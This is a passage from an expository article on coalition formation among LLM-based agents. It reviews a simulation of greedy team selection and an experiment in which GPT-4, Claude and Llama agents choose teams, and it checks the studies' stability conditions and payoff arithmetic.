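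Probable stability is much weaker than core stability. If the samples are random teams of ten drawn from 30 agents, a 5% chance of blocking still allows about 1.5 million blocking coalitions. Agents who actively search for a better team may well find one.

### Choosing agents for a task

Two studies from 2026 apply these ideas to agents built on large language models. Eslami's simulation generated eight artificial agents without running any language models. The agents had levels in six skills, and the 500 simulated tasks needed different mixes of those skills. A team's quality depended on its best member in each skill, with diminishing returns. Each agent added a penalty of 0.05, and a further penalty grew with the number of pairs in the team.

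| Method | Average net utility | Share of the best possible | Average team size |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight agents | 0.262 | 38.8% | 8.00 |
| Random team | 0.453 | 67.1% | 4.46 |
| Greedy rule | 0.671 | 99.5% | 1.96 |
| Best team | 0.675 | 100% | 1.97 |

All eight agents together score poorly because of the assumed costs, which subtract 0.40 for taking part and 0.16 for redundancy. Their average quality before costs is about 0.82, slightly above the best team's 0.78.

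Eslami then changed the assumptions and ran 200 tasks per setting. When he gave some pairs a bonus for working together, which violates submodularity, the greedy rule's share of the best utility fell to 66.1% at its lowest. The rule evaluates agents one at a time, so it can miss two agents who are valuable only as a pair. Random errors in the estimates lowered the share less. At the highest noise level, with errors about as large as the marginal contributions, the rule still achieved 79.2% of the best utility, although it chose the best team in only 3.5% of tasks.

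The simulation tests how well the rule picks one team per task when the utility has this form. It doesn't test whether real language models have such a utility, or whether a partition of the agents would be stable.

Eslami leaves open whether his model has a non-empty core, which depends on what agents receive. If each member received the team's full net utility, a core stable partition would exist, because repeatedly forming the best team from the remaining agents produces one whenever all members of a team receive the same utility.

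His definition instead divides U(N), the utility of the coalition of all agents, into payments so that every group C receives at least U(C). In particular, each agent i must receive at least U({i}). But if U is submodular and U(∅) = 0, U(N) is at most the sum of these solo utilities. Such payments can therefore exist only if U(N) equals that sum, which forces U to be additive. Eslami had already noted that the additive case has a core, and by this argument no other submodular case does.

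### Asking language models which team they prefer

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, used real models: two agents each from GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, all released by early 2024. They gave each agent a level between 0 and 1 in mathematics, facts and logic, based on test questions. A team S is worth

v(S) = (average over the three skills of its best member's level) − 0.15·|S|^1.3,

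and each member receives an equal share, v(S)/|S|. The agents' preferences are reliable only when two shares differ by more than a threshold.

As the earlier section on dividing value showed, equal shares do not guarantee a Nash stable partition. Guo and colleagues prove that one exists under four conditions:

- An agent's shares in any two teams are either equal or differ by at least some gap.
- Every profitable move raises the total value of all teams.
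- Replacing a member with someone at least as good in every skill never lowers a team's value.
- The threshold for reliable preferences is below half the gap.

The second condition alone ensures that a stable partition exists, because it makes any partition with the highest total value Nash stable. The other conditions help show that agents with imperfect judgement find such a partition quickly.

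The experiment does not meet these conditions. Guo and colleagues put the gap at about 0.08 and the thresholds at 0.14 to 0.22, and they acknowledge that the fourth condition fails. Their published skill levels imply a much smaller gap, since the first GPT-4 agent would receive 0.182 in a pair with the other GPT-4 agent and 0.185 with the first Claude agent.

The second condition fails as well. Suppose the first GPT-4 agent leaves a team with both Llama agents to join the other GPT-4 agent and the second Claude agent. Its share rises from 0.036 to 0.041, but the total value of the teams falls by 0.03.

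A Nash stable partition still exists, because every agent does best alone. Under the published formula, an agent would receive at least 0.51 alone, at most 0.19 in a pair and less than 0.05 in any larger team. An agent would therefore gain more than 0.3 by leaving a team to be alone. That gain is well above every estimated threshold, so the agents should reliably have chosen to be alone, but the average team in the main experiment had 2.1 members.

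The experiment had 2,400 episodes, 400 for each of six methods. In each episode, the agents saw a question and the current teams, and one agent at a time could move. The episode ended when no agent wanted to move or after 30 rounds. To check for Nash stability, the researchers asked each agent three times about every possible move and took the majority answer.

| Method | Nash stable episodes | Consistency of repeated answers |
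|---|---|---|
| Random teams | 28.3% | – |
| Each agent joins the team with the highest immediate share | 52.1% | 0.71 |
| Direct question | 41.8% | 0.64 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 58.4% | 0.74 |
| Majority vote over several lines of reasoning | 62.7% | 0.79 |
| Prompt about skills, costs and shares | 73.2% | 0.86 |

The 73.2% therefore measures how often the models stopped requesting moves, rather than how often the teams were stable under the stated payoffs. The results suggest that a more structured prompt makes the models' answers more consistent and makes the models more likely to stop requesting moves. Average accuracy on the questions rose from 0.72 with the direct question to 0.81 with the last prompt. The experiment did not test whether groups would leave together, or how the models would behave if every member received the team's full value.
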